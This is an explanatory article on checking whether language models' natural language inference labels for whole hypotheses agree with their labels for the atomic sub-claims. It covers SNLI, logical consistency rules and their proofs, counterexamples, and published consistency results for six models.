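# Whether language models' verdicts on a hypothesis agree with their verdicts on its sub-claims

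## What does it mean to split a hypothesis into sub-claims?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a statement, called the hypothesis, relates to a text that the reader takes as given, called the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis, contradicts it if the two cannot both be true, and is neutral if it does neither. Researchers have long used NLI to measure how well computer programs understand language. Language models can do the task when given the two texts and asked to choose one of the three labels.

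Most hypotheses contain more than one claim. For example, "Two men cut grass by hand" implies that there are two people, that they are men, that they cut grass, and that they do it by hand. A model can judge the whole hypothesis and then judge each smaller claim in a separate question. Logic limits which combinations of answers can all be correct, so anyone can check the answers against one another without knowing the correct ones.

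### The labels and the dataset

*Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2014) takes an example of each label from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, competitions that began in 2005. A passage on the suicides of Antony and Cleopatra entails "Cleopatra committed suicide." A report that new HIV cases were starting to fall in Europe contradicts "AIDS victims increase in Europe." News that officials are discussing an extension of the Dubai Metro is neutral towards "Dubai Metro will be expanded," since talks can fail. The standard in these challenges is what an ordinary speaker with basic knowledge of the world would infer, which is looser than formal proof.

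The main experiments on sub-claims use the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it from captions of Flickr photos (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). About 2,500 online workers each saw a caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, puppies chasing a stick as a possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as a false one. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses.

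In SNLI, four more people labeled about a tenth of the pairs. The reference label for each of these pairs, the one that counts as correct, is the label that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority. People agreed least on the neutral label.

SNLI treats the two sentences in a pair as descriptions of the same scene. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Without SNLI's rule, hardly any pair of captions would count as a contradiction, because a second boat or group of people could always be somewhere else.

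### One hypothesis and its six atoms

The central study of the subject is Srikanth and Rudinger's *NLI under the Microscope* (2025). In one of its examples, the premise describes a father and his daughter, dressed in American colours, riding a lawn mower down a street. The hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand," and the reference label is contradiction. The paper splits the hypothesis into six atoms, which are small claims that each state one piece of information. The labels below are from the paper, and the reasons explain the reading behind each one.

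| Atom | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are two people. | Entailed | A father and a daughter make two. |
| There are two people who are men. | Contradicted | The daughter is not a man. |
| There are people cutting. | Entailed | They are riding a machine for cutting. |
| There are people cutting grass. | Entailed | Grass is what a lawn mower cuts. |
| There is a method of cutting grass. | Entailed | The mower is the method. |
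| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | Contradicted | A ride-on mower is not hand work. |

Two atoms produce the contradiction, and either would have been enough, because the hypothesis is false if any part of it is false. The first also depends on the single-scene convention, which requires the hypothesis to be about the people in the photo. Without that convention, the first atom could be true of two men standing across the road.

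The labels on the third and fourth atoms are generous. People who drive a mower down a street in patriotic dress are probably in a parade, but a strict reader could call both atoms neutral. That would not change the verdict on the whole hypothesis, because other atoms contradict the premise. If the hypothesis were neutral or entailed, a borderline atom like these could determine whether the verdict on the hypothesis agrees with the verdicts on its atoms.

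The atoms follow a scheme from linguistics in which a sentence becomes a list of simple statements about an event and its participants. Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate it with "The juggler performs at a party":

∃x₁ ∃e (Juggler(x₁) ∧ Perform(e) ∧ Agent(e, x₁) ∧ ∃x₂ (Party(x₂) ∧ At(e, x₂)))

In words, there is someone x₁ and an event e such that x₁ is a juggler, e is a performing, x₁ is the one who does it, and there is a party x₂ at which it happens. Each statement joined by ∧ ("and") can become a short English sentence, and those sentences are the atoms. This explains why their wording is stilted and why they overlap. For example, "There are people cutting grass" implies "There are people cutting."

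An atom is valid if the hypothesis entails it. Automatic splitting sometimes produces invalid atoms. From a sentence about a man who "sweeps up" a spill, one program produced the atom "The thing being swept is up." A set of atoms is complete if together they entail the hypothesis. For "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city," a program produced eight atoms but omitted that the movie is in the city. Even the lawn mower list is complete only under the single-scene convention, since no atom explicitly identifies the men as the ones cutting.

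Researchers differ widely in how finely they split hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger got 3,263 atoms from 1,000 SNLI hypotheses, more than three each. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, ran a different splitting program on SNLI's test hypotheses and found a single atom in 89.2% of them. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, asked for the fewest facts that cover the meaning, and got one atom for 63.6% of hypotheses and two for 31.8%. The hypotheses are much the same kind of sentence, so the gap comes from the method. The choice of method affects any measurement of agreement, because a model whose only atom is the hypothesis itself just has to give the same verdict on one sentence twice, while a model given six atoms has six chances to be inconsistent.

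### Accuracy and consistency

The whole verdict is the model's label for the full hypothesis, and an atom verdict is its label for one atom. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches the reference label. Consistency is how often the whole verdict and the atom verdicts fit one another, whether or not they are correct. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, calling a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true and a set of predictions inconsistent if it breaks a known rule.

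A model can give consistent verdicts without understanding the examples. A model that answers "entailed" to every question would label the lawn mower hypothesis and all six of its atoms as entailed. These verdicts are consistent, but the verdict on the whole hypothesis is wrong, and so are two of the atom verdicts. In the sample of 1,000 SNLI examples that Srikanth and Rudinger used, 36% have the reference label entailment, so this model would be 36% accurate and 100% consistent.

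A model could correctly call the lawn mower hypothesis a contradiction and still answer "entailed" for all six atoms. If the premise entailed every atom, it would also entail the full hypothesis, so the model's atom verdicts are inconsistent with its verdict on the hypothesis. Accuracy on full hypotheses counts this example as correct and does not reveal the inconsistency.

Li and colleagues found this in a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, that scored about 90% on SNLI's test set. They tested it on a rule about three sentences: if the first entails the second, and the second contradicts the third, then the first must contradict the third. The model broke the rule on about 46% of the triples where its own answers met both conditions. They also point out that a model can satisfy an "if … then" rule trivially by never meeting its condition, so they count violations both over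 all examples and over only those where the condition holds. The always-"entailed" model satisfies this rule trivially because it never answers "contradiction".

Newer models still show this gap, though the recent evidence comes from a different kind of question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each one four ways, for instance with a double negation. In tests run in April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Another model, o4-mini, answered 98.6% of the originals correctly and got all five versions right for 96.9%. Getting all five right is a stricter test than consistency as defined here, because a model that gave five wrong but mutually consistent answers would fail it.

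### Why researchers want the verdicts to agree

The always-"entailed" model shows that agreement alone proves little. Srikanth and Rudinger call agreement "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence that a model has understood the situation. A person who says that the lawn mower caption contradicts the hypothesis can identify the conflict and will also agree that there are two people. If a model gives the right label for the whole hypothesis but cannot identify a conflicting part, it is unclear how it arrived at that label.

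That suspicion is especially warranted for SNLI, because the workers who wrote its hypotheses left patterns in their wording from which a model can learn to guess the label. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for looking inside the hypothesis, since a single label for the whole sentence doesn't show whether a model was right for the wrong reasons. Atom verdicts also help to locate a mistake. A model that goes wrong only on the atom about the men has a different problem from one that goes wrong on "by hand."

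Agreement among a model's own answers does not show that they are correct, because a model that gives the same answer to everything can agree with itself and still be wrong. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) argues that people could verify the correctness of logically consistent models directly, without complicated benchmarks, but it defines consistency more broadly. Its definition also forbids a model to contradict a body of known facts, and so requires accuracy about those facts.

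### Earlier ways of splitting

Researchers were checking hypotheses piece by piece before modern language models existed. Hickl and Bensley (2007), in *A Discourse Commitment-Based Framework for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, built a system that listed the simple propositions a reader could draw from a text and from a hypothesis, then looked for a match between the two lists. From one sentence about a ship named after Harriet Lane, a president's niece, it drew about thirty propositions. One was that Lane served at the White House, which supported the hypothesis that she worked there. The system correctly judged about 80% of the text-hypothesis pairs in that year's Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge.

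Levy, Zesch and colleagues (2013), in *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment*, used parts closer to today's atoms. Building on work by Nielsen and others from 2009, they compared students' answers in science quizzes with model answers. Suppose the model answer is that the main job of muscles is to move bones, and a student writes that muscles generate movement in the body. The student has covered the link between muscles and moving but not the link between moving and bones. Levy and colleagues then graded a whole answer as correct if it covered every part. Even with human judgments of the parts, this rule did not fully reproduce the teachers' grades, because teachers forgave small omissions and the dataset's makers had dropped some of the parts.

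Cabrio and Magnini introduced the term "atomic inference pairs" in 2014, but they meant something different by "atomic." Each pair isolates one linguistic step between text and hypothesis, such as a synonym or a change of word order. For example, one text in their data mentions "Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderon," and the hypothesis calls Calderon the outgoing president. They split this into three pairs. Two only rearrange the phrase and are entailed, while the third replaces "new" with "outgoing" and is a contradiction. The 51 contradictory examples in their sample gave 120 atomic pairs, of which 66 were entailed. A contradictory hypothesis usually conflicts with the text in one or two places and agrees with much of the rest, as in the lawn mower example.

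Later systems built the splitting into the model's decision. Stacey and colleagues (2022) labelled spans of the hypothesis, while Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, labelled short facts drawn mainly from the premise. In both, fixed rules turn the labels of the parts into a label for the whole, so the two must agree. Srikanth and Rudinger instead asked general language models, not trained to combine such judgments, about the hypothesis and its sub-claims separately, and checked whether the answers were consistent.

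In 2026, Huang extended decomposition to training data made of atoms, and Vethiappan and colleagues extended it to images, judging SNLI hypotheses against the photographs. They found that showing the model all the facts together, as parts of one claim, gave slightly better results than not splitting the hypothesis. Judging each fact in isolation gave worse results than not splitting it, seemingly because an atom can lose some of its meaning outside its sentence.

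## Which agreements between the whole and its parts does logic require?

Srikanth and Rudinger's consistency test uses three rules. Given the label of the whole hypothesis (H), each rule limits the labels that H's valid atoms can have against the same premise (P).

- The entailment rule: if P entails H, then P entails every atom.
- The contradiction rule: if P contradicts H, then P contradicts at least one atom.
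- The neutral rule: if P is neutral towards H, then P is neutral towards at least one atom and contradicts none.

The entailment and neutral rules follow from what the labels mean, given the right kind of atoms, but the contradiction rule does not. A model can break the contradiction rule while answering every question correctly. However, Stacey and colleagues, who trained a model on much the same rules in 2022, wrote that all three follow from "the inherent nature of NLI."

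Researchers also work from the atoms to the whole. Srikanth and Rudinger compute an induced label for H from a model's atom verdicts: entailment if the model labels every atom as entailed by P, contradiction if it labels any atom as contradicted by P, and neutral otherwise. Huang uses the same scheme. Each direction needs its own proof, because a rule can hold in one and fail in the other.

### Validity and completeness

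The proofs define the labels by the situations in which the premise P is true. P entails a statement if the statement is true in all of them, contradicts it if the statement is false in all of them, and is neutral if it is true in some and false in others. A premise that contradicts itself is true in no situation, so it would both entail and contradict every statement. The proofs therefore assume that P is true in at least one situation, which gives every statement exactly one label.

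In these terms, an atom is valid if it is true wherever H is true, and a set of atoms is complete if H is true wherever all of them are true. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, put the same two conditions on sub-claims about whether an AI agent finished its task, asking for parts that are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient." For instance, an agent that had to fix a bug succeeded if the bug is gone and the repair caused no new ones. When both conditions hold, the hypothesis is equivalent to its atoms joined by "and":

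H ≡ a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₙ

The entailment rule follows from validity alone. If P entails H, then H is true in every situation where P is true. A valid atom is true whenever H is true, so P entails the atom too. This holds even if the list leaves out other atoms.

Validity also implies that if P contradicts an atom, P contradicts H. The atom is false in every situation where P is true, and H cannot be true when the atom is false. A premise that is neutral towards H therefore cannot contradict any valid atom, which is half of the neutral rule.

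Neither result holds if some atoms are invalid. The hypothesis "Some of the children are eating" suggests to most listeners that not all of them are, but does not entail it. The premise "All of the children are eating" entails the hypothesis but contradicts the suggestion. If the suggestion were listed as an atom, a model that judged both correctly would appear to contradict itself. Srikanth and Rudinger rejected such suggestions where they checked atoms by hand.

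If P entails every atom, completeness guarantees that P also entails H, because wherever P is true, all the atoms are true, and therefore so is H. This holds even if the atoms are not valid.

When a set of atoms omits part of the hypothesis, a premise can entail every atom and still contradict the hypothesis. For example, the eight atoms for "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city" omit that the movie is in the city. If the premise is that a man and a woman are driving into the city for dinner on their way to a movie in the suburbs, it entails all eight atoms but contradicts the hypothesis.

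The rest of the neutral rule needs both conditions. If P is neutral towards H, it contradicts no atom, because the atoms are valid. P also cannot entail every atom, because the set is complete and P would then entail H. P is therefore neutral towards at least one atom.

### A contradiction that no single atom contains

Srikanth and Rudinger note in an appendix that their check on contradictions depends on complete atoms. That is true, but completeness is not enough. Take this pair:

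- P: "Exactly one of the two women carries an umbrella."
- H: "The older woman and the younger woman both carry umbrellas."

The hypothesis splits into "The older woman carries an umbrella" and "The younger woman carries an umbrella." Both atoms are valid, and together they cover everything in H. The premise allows two situations, one where the older woman has the umbrella and one where the younger woman does. Each atom is true in one situation and false in the other, so P is neutral towards both atoms. H is false in both situations, so P contradicts H.

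A model that correctly labels the hypothesis a contradiction and both atoms neutral still breaks the contradiction rule, so it is counted as inconsistent. The label induced from the atoms is neutral, which is wrong even though both atom labels are right. A model that gave the same atom labels but wrongly labeled the hypothesis neutral would pass the test.

No other formula for combining the labels can fix this, because the atom labels do not determine the label of the whole. If the premise is changed to "An older woman and a younger woman are walking in the rain," the atoms are still neutral, but the whole hypothesis is now neutral too. The same two atom labels therefore occur with a contradiction under the original premise and a neutral hypothesis under the new one.

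Other researchers have described the same pattern without applying it to these rules. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give three statements: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two can be true together, but not all three. If the first is the premise and the other two are joined as the hypothesis, the example has the same structure as the umbrella case.

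Song and colleagues also built such sets from SNLI sentences. One set consists of three statements: any couple strolling down a street hand in hand is walking together, no couple is walking together, and some couple is either strolling down a street hand in hand or walking together. Formally, the conflict needs all three, but every reader already knows the first, so most people would see a conflict between the other two. Whether a contradiction is spread over several statements can therefore depend on the judge's background knowledge.

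*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies claims that a program collects from many documents. It calls a group of claims a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" if they cannot all be true, but the claims in any smaller group taken from it can. The umbrella premise and its two atoms form such a group. The paper points out that checking each half of an inconsistent set separately misses any conflict that needs claims from both halves. Judging atoms one at a time has the same weakness.

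Checking atoms in pairs would catch the umbrella case, but not every case. He and colleagues describe chains of claims in which each claim states whether one yes-or-no value matches the next, and a final claim links the last value back to the first. A simple version uses four lamps in a row. The premise is that the first lamp is on and the last is off, and the hypothesis is that every two neighbouring lamps are in the same state. This gives three atoms, one for each neighbouring pair. Any two of them are compatible with the premise, because the change from on to off can happen at the remaining pair, but all three together are not. With a longer row, the conflict appears only in a larger group of atoms.

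An earlier paper, *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024), reports some success with pairs of claims. Its three claims are that the earth is flat, that the earth has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT sometimes gave a lower consistency rating to the first and third claims as a pair, and the paper takes this as a sign that the hidden inconsistency can be detected. But a flat earth with a red sky would satisfy both claims, so the pair is consistent by the strict definition. The low rating is therefore an error, though it happens to coincide with a real inconsistency among all three claims.

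### How far the contradiction rule can be trusted

If the atoms are complete, the rule can fail only when P is neutral towards at least two of them. Suppose P contradicts H and entails every atom except one. Wherever P is true, H is false and the other atoms are true. The remaining atom must then be false, so P contradicts it, as the rule requires. The rule therefore cannot fail for a hypothesis with only one atom, and most hypotheses in Huang's data had only one.

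Logic imposes a weaker requirement: if P contradicts H and the atoms are complete, P does not entail at least one atom. The model in the lawn mower example violates this requirement, since it answered "contradiction" for the hypothesis and "entailed" for all six atoms. A model that answers "contradiction" for the whole, "neutral" for one atom and "entailed" for the rest meets the requirement but is still inconsistent, because if P contradicts H and entails every atom except one, it must contradict the remaining atom. The doubtful cases are those where the model answers "contradiction" for the whole, "neutral" for two or more atoms, and "contradiction" for none. Srikanth and Rudinger's score counts these as failures too, although some of them may be correct.

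If the atoms are valid and complete and every atom verdict is correct, an induced label of "entailment" or "contradiction" must be right, but an induced "neutral" can be wrong. When it is wrong, the true label is always "contradiction," because a premise that entailed H would also entail every atom.

Such cases are probably rare in SNLI. Its hypotheses are short, and a worker asked for a definitely false caption will usually change something obvious, such as putting the dogs on a couch. Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 examples on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was inconsistent. They do not discuss this problem among the causes, though they do not present their list as complete. The problem is more likely in texts with totals, schedules or limited places. If Mara spent $80 in a shop, she may have paid $50 there for a lamp or $40 for a rug, but not both.

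Some methods reduce the problem by changing the parts. Stacey and colleagues' 2022 system judges short spans of the hypothesis and longer spans made by joining neighbouring ones. A joined span can contain a conflict that its pieces do not. In the umbrella case, however, only the full hypothesis contains the conflict, and a system that relies on that span is judging the whole hypothesis rather than its parts. King and colleagues instead require the sub-claims to be independent given the evidence. The umbrella sub-claims are not independent, since anyone who learns that the older woman has the umbrella also learns that the younger one does not.

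Splitting the premise leads to a similar gap. Stacey and colleagues' 2024 system compares the hypothesis with one fact from the premise at a time. It outputs "contradiction" if any fact contradicts the hypothesis, "entailment" if none does but at least one entails the whole hypothesis, and "neutral" otherwise. It therefore outputs "neutral" when the hypothesis follows only from two facts together.

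One of their examples is the hypothesis "The album hit number 23 in 1992." The premise gives the release date, November 1992, in one fact and the chart position in another, so they have a language model write an extra fact with the hypothesis in view. Here that fact combines the date and the position, although the album could still have reached number 23 in early 1993. They found that strong results on Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset than SNLI, did not require reasoning across several facts, but they warn that other datasets may require it.

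The umbrella case also differs from the claims that Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) study in *When Verification Fails*. In those claims, the evidence does contradict one particular part, but a reader has to combine several pieces of evidence to notice.

### Hypotheses that do not split into "and"

The rules treat a hypothesis as a list of claims joined by "and," but many sentences do not have that form. One can still treat the whole sentence as a single atom, which is valid and complete but reveals nothing new. *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking system, falls back on this when its program cannot produce a usable split.

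Sentences with "or" are the simplest case. "The man is buying tea or coffee" entails neither "The man is buying tea" nor "The man is buying coffee", so neither is a valid atom. If a program lists both as atoms, the premise "The man is buying only tea" entails the hypothesis but contradicts the atom "The man is buying coffee".

Whether a negated hypothesis splits into separate claims depends on what the negation covers. "The man is wearing neither a hat nor gloves" splits into two claims, that he is not wearing a hat and that he is not wearing gloves. "The man is not wearing both a hat and gloves" does not split, because it is true if either one is missing.

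Whether a claim splits into sub-claims also depends on its quantifier, the word for how many. "Every review mentions vegan options" splits into one claim per review if the list of reviews is fixed, but "Most reviews mention vegan options" does not, since it entails nothing about any particular review. *Evergreen* (2026), a system that checks claims about collections of records, writes such claims as logical formulas with a count in them. It turns proportions into counts by multiplying by the number of records, so "at least half" of 200 reviews becomes "at least 100." The verdict on the whole claim still depends on the verdicts on individual reviews, but a count combines them instead of an "and."

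A causal claim can be split into atoms only if one of them states the causal link. "The road closed because the bridge collapsed" entails that the road closed and that the bridge collapsed. Both could be true and the causal claim false, for example if the road had closed a week earlier for a parade. A complete list therefore also needs the atom that the collapse caused the closure. That atom already entails the other two, so it is hardly smaller than the original sentence.

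*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which the verdict depends on the causal link. A scientific claim states that a gene variant, APOE4, has two chemical effects in lab-grown neurons, "causing GABA neuron degeneration," the breakdown of one type of nerve cell. The correct verdict is that the evidence refutes the claim, but the system judged it supported when assessing it as a whole. After splitting the claim, the system accepted the two chemical effects but rejected the sub-claim that APOE4 causes the degeneration, which gave the correct verdict. However, the split may have changed the meaning slightly, because the original can be read as attributing the degeneration to the two chemical effects, while the sub-claim attributes it directly to APOE4.

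A program that drops the speaker from reported speech creates an invalid atom. For example, "The mayor says the bridge is safe" does not entail that the bridge is safe. To prevent such losses, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, including who said what, causes and conditions, order in time, comparisons and negation.

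Gaddam and colleagues also have the model return a logical formula along with the atoms. For "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024," the formula requires every part to hold. For other claims it can contain "or," "not" or "if … then." The formula gives the right structure, but the labels of the parts still don't always determine the label of the whole. Suppose the premise and the hypothesis are both "The train arrives at 8 or at 9." The premise entails the hypothesis, because they are the same sentence, but it is neutral towards each arrival time. A premise with no information about the train would also be neutral towards both times, and it would not entail the hypothesis.

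### When "a person" could be anyone

Splitting can also break the connection between the atoms and the people or things they describe. The logical formula for "The juggler performs at a party" begins with "there is someone x₁," and everything after that is about the same x₁. If each piece becomes a separate sentence with its own "there is," the connection disappears:

∃x (Juggler(x) ∧ Performs(x)) is not equivalent to ∃x Juggler(x) ∧ ∃x Performs(x)

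The hypothesis requires one person who is a juggler and performs. Its sub-claims require only that there is a juggler and that someone performs. The premise "A juggler watches a singer perform at a party" entails that there is a juggler, a performance, a performer and a party, but not that the juggler performs. Each sub-claim follows from the hypothesis, but the set is incomplete because it omits that the juggler is the one performing.

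Contradictions can disappear in the same way. Suppose the premise is "A girl is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis is "The girl is running." If both describe the same girl, the premise contradicts the hypothesis. But the atom "There is a person running" could be true of somebody else, so on a literal reading the premise is neutral towards it. Srikanth and Rudinger observed that their atoms sometimes lose this implied connection to the premise, and that this can lead to inconsistent verdicts. Wording the atom as "The girl is running" would keep the connection.

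How far a judge should assume that two sentences describe the same scene is a matter of convention. Without SNLI's single-scene convention, only sweeping statements, such as "Nobody is running," could produce a contradiction. But Bowman and colleagues point out that the assumption can go too far, since if any two sentences had to describe the same event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today." Having both sentences describe a single photo avoids most of this problem. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that the dog was the most prominent thing in the photo and probably the only dog in it.

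In the earlier paper *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) assume that matching noun phrases refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence that they do not. Their program also tries to filter out pairs about different things, since a diameter of 25 miles for Pluto's moon does not conflict with 5,100 kilometres for Titan. They argue that entailment does not need this filter, because a claim that the text does not support is not entailed. Bowman and colleagues' examples suggest that reference matters for entailment too, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

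De Marneffe and colleagues also define contradiction more loosely than the proofs above do. They say two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" count as a contradiction, although each could have sold the other a boat. Under this definition, a contradicted atom still makes the whole hypothesis a contradiction, because a hypothesis is never more likely than a claim it entails. The results that depend on completeness may not hold, because a hypothesis can be unlikely even when each of its atoms is likely.

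The table below uses the strict definitions and covers cases where the premise is possible and the atoms refer to the same things as the hypothesis does. It lists the two parts of the neutral rule separately and includes the converse rules that produce induced labels.

| Rule | Direction | What the atoms need | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P entails H, P entails every atom. | Whole to atoms | Validity | Theorem |
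| If P contradicts H, P contradicts at least one atom. | Whole to atoms | Completeness, which is enough only if P is neutral towards fewer than two atoms | Working assumption |
| If P contradicts H, there is at least one atom that P does not entail. | Whole to atoms | Completeness | Theorem |
| If P is neutral towards H, P contradicts no atom. | Whole to atoms | Validity | Theorem |
| If P is neutral towards H, P is neutral towards at least one atom. | Whole to atoms | Validity and completeness | Theorem |
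| If P entails every atom, P entails H. | Atoms to whole | Completeness | Theorem |
| If P contradicts an atom, P contradicts H. | Atoms to whole | Validity | Theorem |
| If P contradicts no atom and is neutral towards at least one, P is neutral towards H. | Atoms to whole | Validity and completeness, which are enough only if P is neutral towards exactly one atom | Working assumption |

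## How is the test run, and how often do models fail it?

Srikanth and Rudinger drew 1,000 examples at random from SNLI's test set and asked six language models about each one. Each model labelled the whole hypothesis, decided which atoms the hypothesis entails, and then labelled those atoms against the premise. GPT-4o, the most consistent model, broke one of the three rules on about one example in eight, while GPT-3.5-turbo, the least consistent, did so on about one in four.

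### Writing the atoms

Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote the atoms for all six models, and it was also one of the six. Its prompt asked for facts "strictly logically entailed from the given sentence," each of which makes sense on its own. The prompt also contained sentences that Srikanth and Rudinger had split by hand, following the event formulas from linguistics. The formula for "The juggler performs at a party" joins five statements, and each can become a short sentence:

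| Part of the formula | Possible atom |
|---|---|
| Juggler(x₁) | There is a juggler. |
| Perform(e) | There is a performance. |
| Agent(e, x₁) | The one who performs is the juggler. |
| Party(x₂) | There is a party. |
| At(e, x₂) | The performance is at the party. |

Splitting by event gives the action its own atom, in addition to those for the people and things involved. Every model received the same list of 3,263 atoms.

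### Asking the models

Every question uses the same prompt template. It begins with twelve solved examples, four for each label, from a part of SNLI that does not overlap with the test set. A premise and a hypothesis follow, and the model has to answer with one of the three labels.

For each of the 1,000 examples, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model labels the premise with the full hypothesis. This is the whole verdict.
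2. The model labels the hypothesis with each atom, so the hypothesis now takes the premise's place. An atom stays in the test only if the model answers "entailed."
3. The model labels the premise with each remaining atom. These are the atom verdicts.
4. Srikanth and Rudinger check the atom verdicts against the rule for the whole verdict.

A model that accepts every atom answers 7,526 questions in total.

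The prompt requires the model to give the label before a one-line explanation, so the explanation cannot help it find the label. The scores therefore measure quick judgments made without written reasoning. The solved examples are all ordinary SNLI pairs, so they don't show how to label atoms with unusual wording, such as "The method of cutting grass is by hand."

### Why each model selects its own atoms

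Srikanth and Rudinger had each model judge whether the SNLI hypotheses entail their atoms, instead of checking by hand. They reasoned that a model that accepts an atom as part of the hypothesis should judge the two consistently. Without this step, a model could fail because of mistakes Llama-3-8B made in writing the atoms. For example, from "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee," Llama-3-8B produced the atom "The thing people are trying to get is down." A model that rejects this atom is not asked to compare it with the premise.

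The step also makes some failures conclusive. Suppose a model answers that P entails H, that H entails an atom, and that P does not entail the atom. At least one of these answers is wrong, because anything that follows from H also follows from a premise that entails H. This holds even if the atom is invalid, because then the model was wrong to answer that H entails it. A model also contradicts itself if it labels H neutral but answers that H entails an atom and that P contradicts that atom.

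Other failures are less certain because they depend on completeness, and the model is never asked whether the accepted atoms together make up the whole hypothesis. When the verdict on the whole hypothesis is "contradiction," the conflict may also come from several atoms combined, as in the umbrella example.

Each model rejects different atoms, so the six models are not tested on exactly the same atoms. Rejecting atoms can raise or lower a model's score. When the verdict on the whole hypothesis is "entailment," each rejected atom removes a chance to fail, and a model that rejected all of them would satisfy the rule trivially. When that verdict is "contradiction" or "neutral," the model may reject an atom it needs to satisfy the rule.

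### The score as a formula

Let L(x, y) be the model's label for statement y when text x is the premise. For example number i, the accepted atoms are those that the model says Hᵢ entails:

Aᵢ = {a : L(Hᵢ, a) = entailment}

Let Iᵢ be the label induced from the model's verdicts on these atoms: entailment if all are entailed, contradiction if any is contradicted, and neutral otherwise. When the model has accepted at least one atom, each of the three consistency rules holds only when the whole verdict is the same as the induced label. Srikanth and Rudinger define their score in words, as the percentage of examples that satisfy the rules, which is equivalent to:

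Consistency = (number of examples where L(Pᵢ, Hᵢ) = Iᵢ) ÷ (number of examples)

This formula does not use the reference label. A third measure, induced-label accuracy, is how often the induced label matches the reference label. A model that picked its verdicts on whole hypotheses at random would score about 33% on consistency, whatever its atom verdicts were.

### Three worked examples

The following examples are invented, as are the model's answers.

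In one example, the premise is "A boy in a wetsuit is carrying a surfboard across the sand," and the hypothesis is "A boy is carrying a surfboard to his brother's car." The model correctly answers "neutral." The hypothesis is split into five atoms, or sub-claims: there is a boy, he is carrying a surfboard, he is taking it to a car, the car belongs to his brother, and he has finished surfing. The model rejects the last atom because the hypothesis does not entail it. It labels the first two entailed and the two about the car neutral. A neutral verdict is consistent when at least one atom is neutral and none are contradicted, so this example is consistent.

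In one example, the premise is "A chef is slicing onions in a restaurant kitchen," and the hypothesis is "A chef is preparing food indoors." The model correctly answers "entailment" and accepts three atoms: there is a chef, the chef is preparing food, and the chef is indoors. It labels the first two entailed but the third neutral. The entailment rule requires all three to be entailed, so the model's labels are inconsistent.

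In one example, the premise is "Two girls are playing chess in a library," and the hypothesis is "Two sisters are playing a board game." The reference label is neutral, because the girls may not be related, but the model answers "entailment." It also labels all three atoms entailed: that there are two people, that they are sisters, and that they are playing a board game. Its verdicts are consistent, although it is wrong about the hypothesis and about the sisters.

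| Example | Reference label | Whole verdict | Induced label | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfboard | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Yes |
| Chef | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | No |
| Chess players | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment | Yes |

Over these three examples, the model's accuracy and consistency are both 67%, though the two scores come from different pairs of examples. Its induced-label accuracy is 33%.

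A different choice of atoms would change the result. If the model had rejected "The chef is indoors," the chef example would have passed. If it had rejected both atoms about the car, the surfboard example would have failed, even though its verdicts on the whole hypothesis and every other atom were correct.

### Results for the six models

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. The figures are percentages.

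| Model | Accuracy on whole hypotheses | Consistency | Consistency when the whole verdict is right | Consistency when the whole verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

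The best models are about as accurate as a person. Bowman and colleagues found that one person's label matched the reference label 89.0% of the time, which slightly overstates human accuracy because each person's vote helped to decide the reference label. Models trained specifically on the task do somewhat better. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) lists SNLI accuracies of around 90% for several such models and 94.7% for the best.

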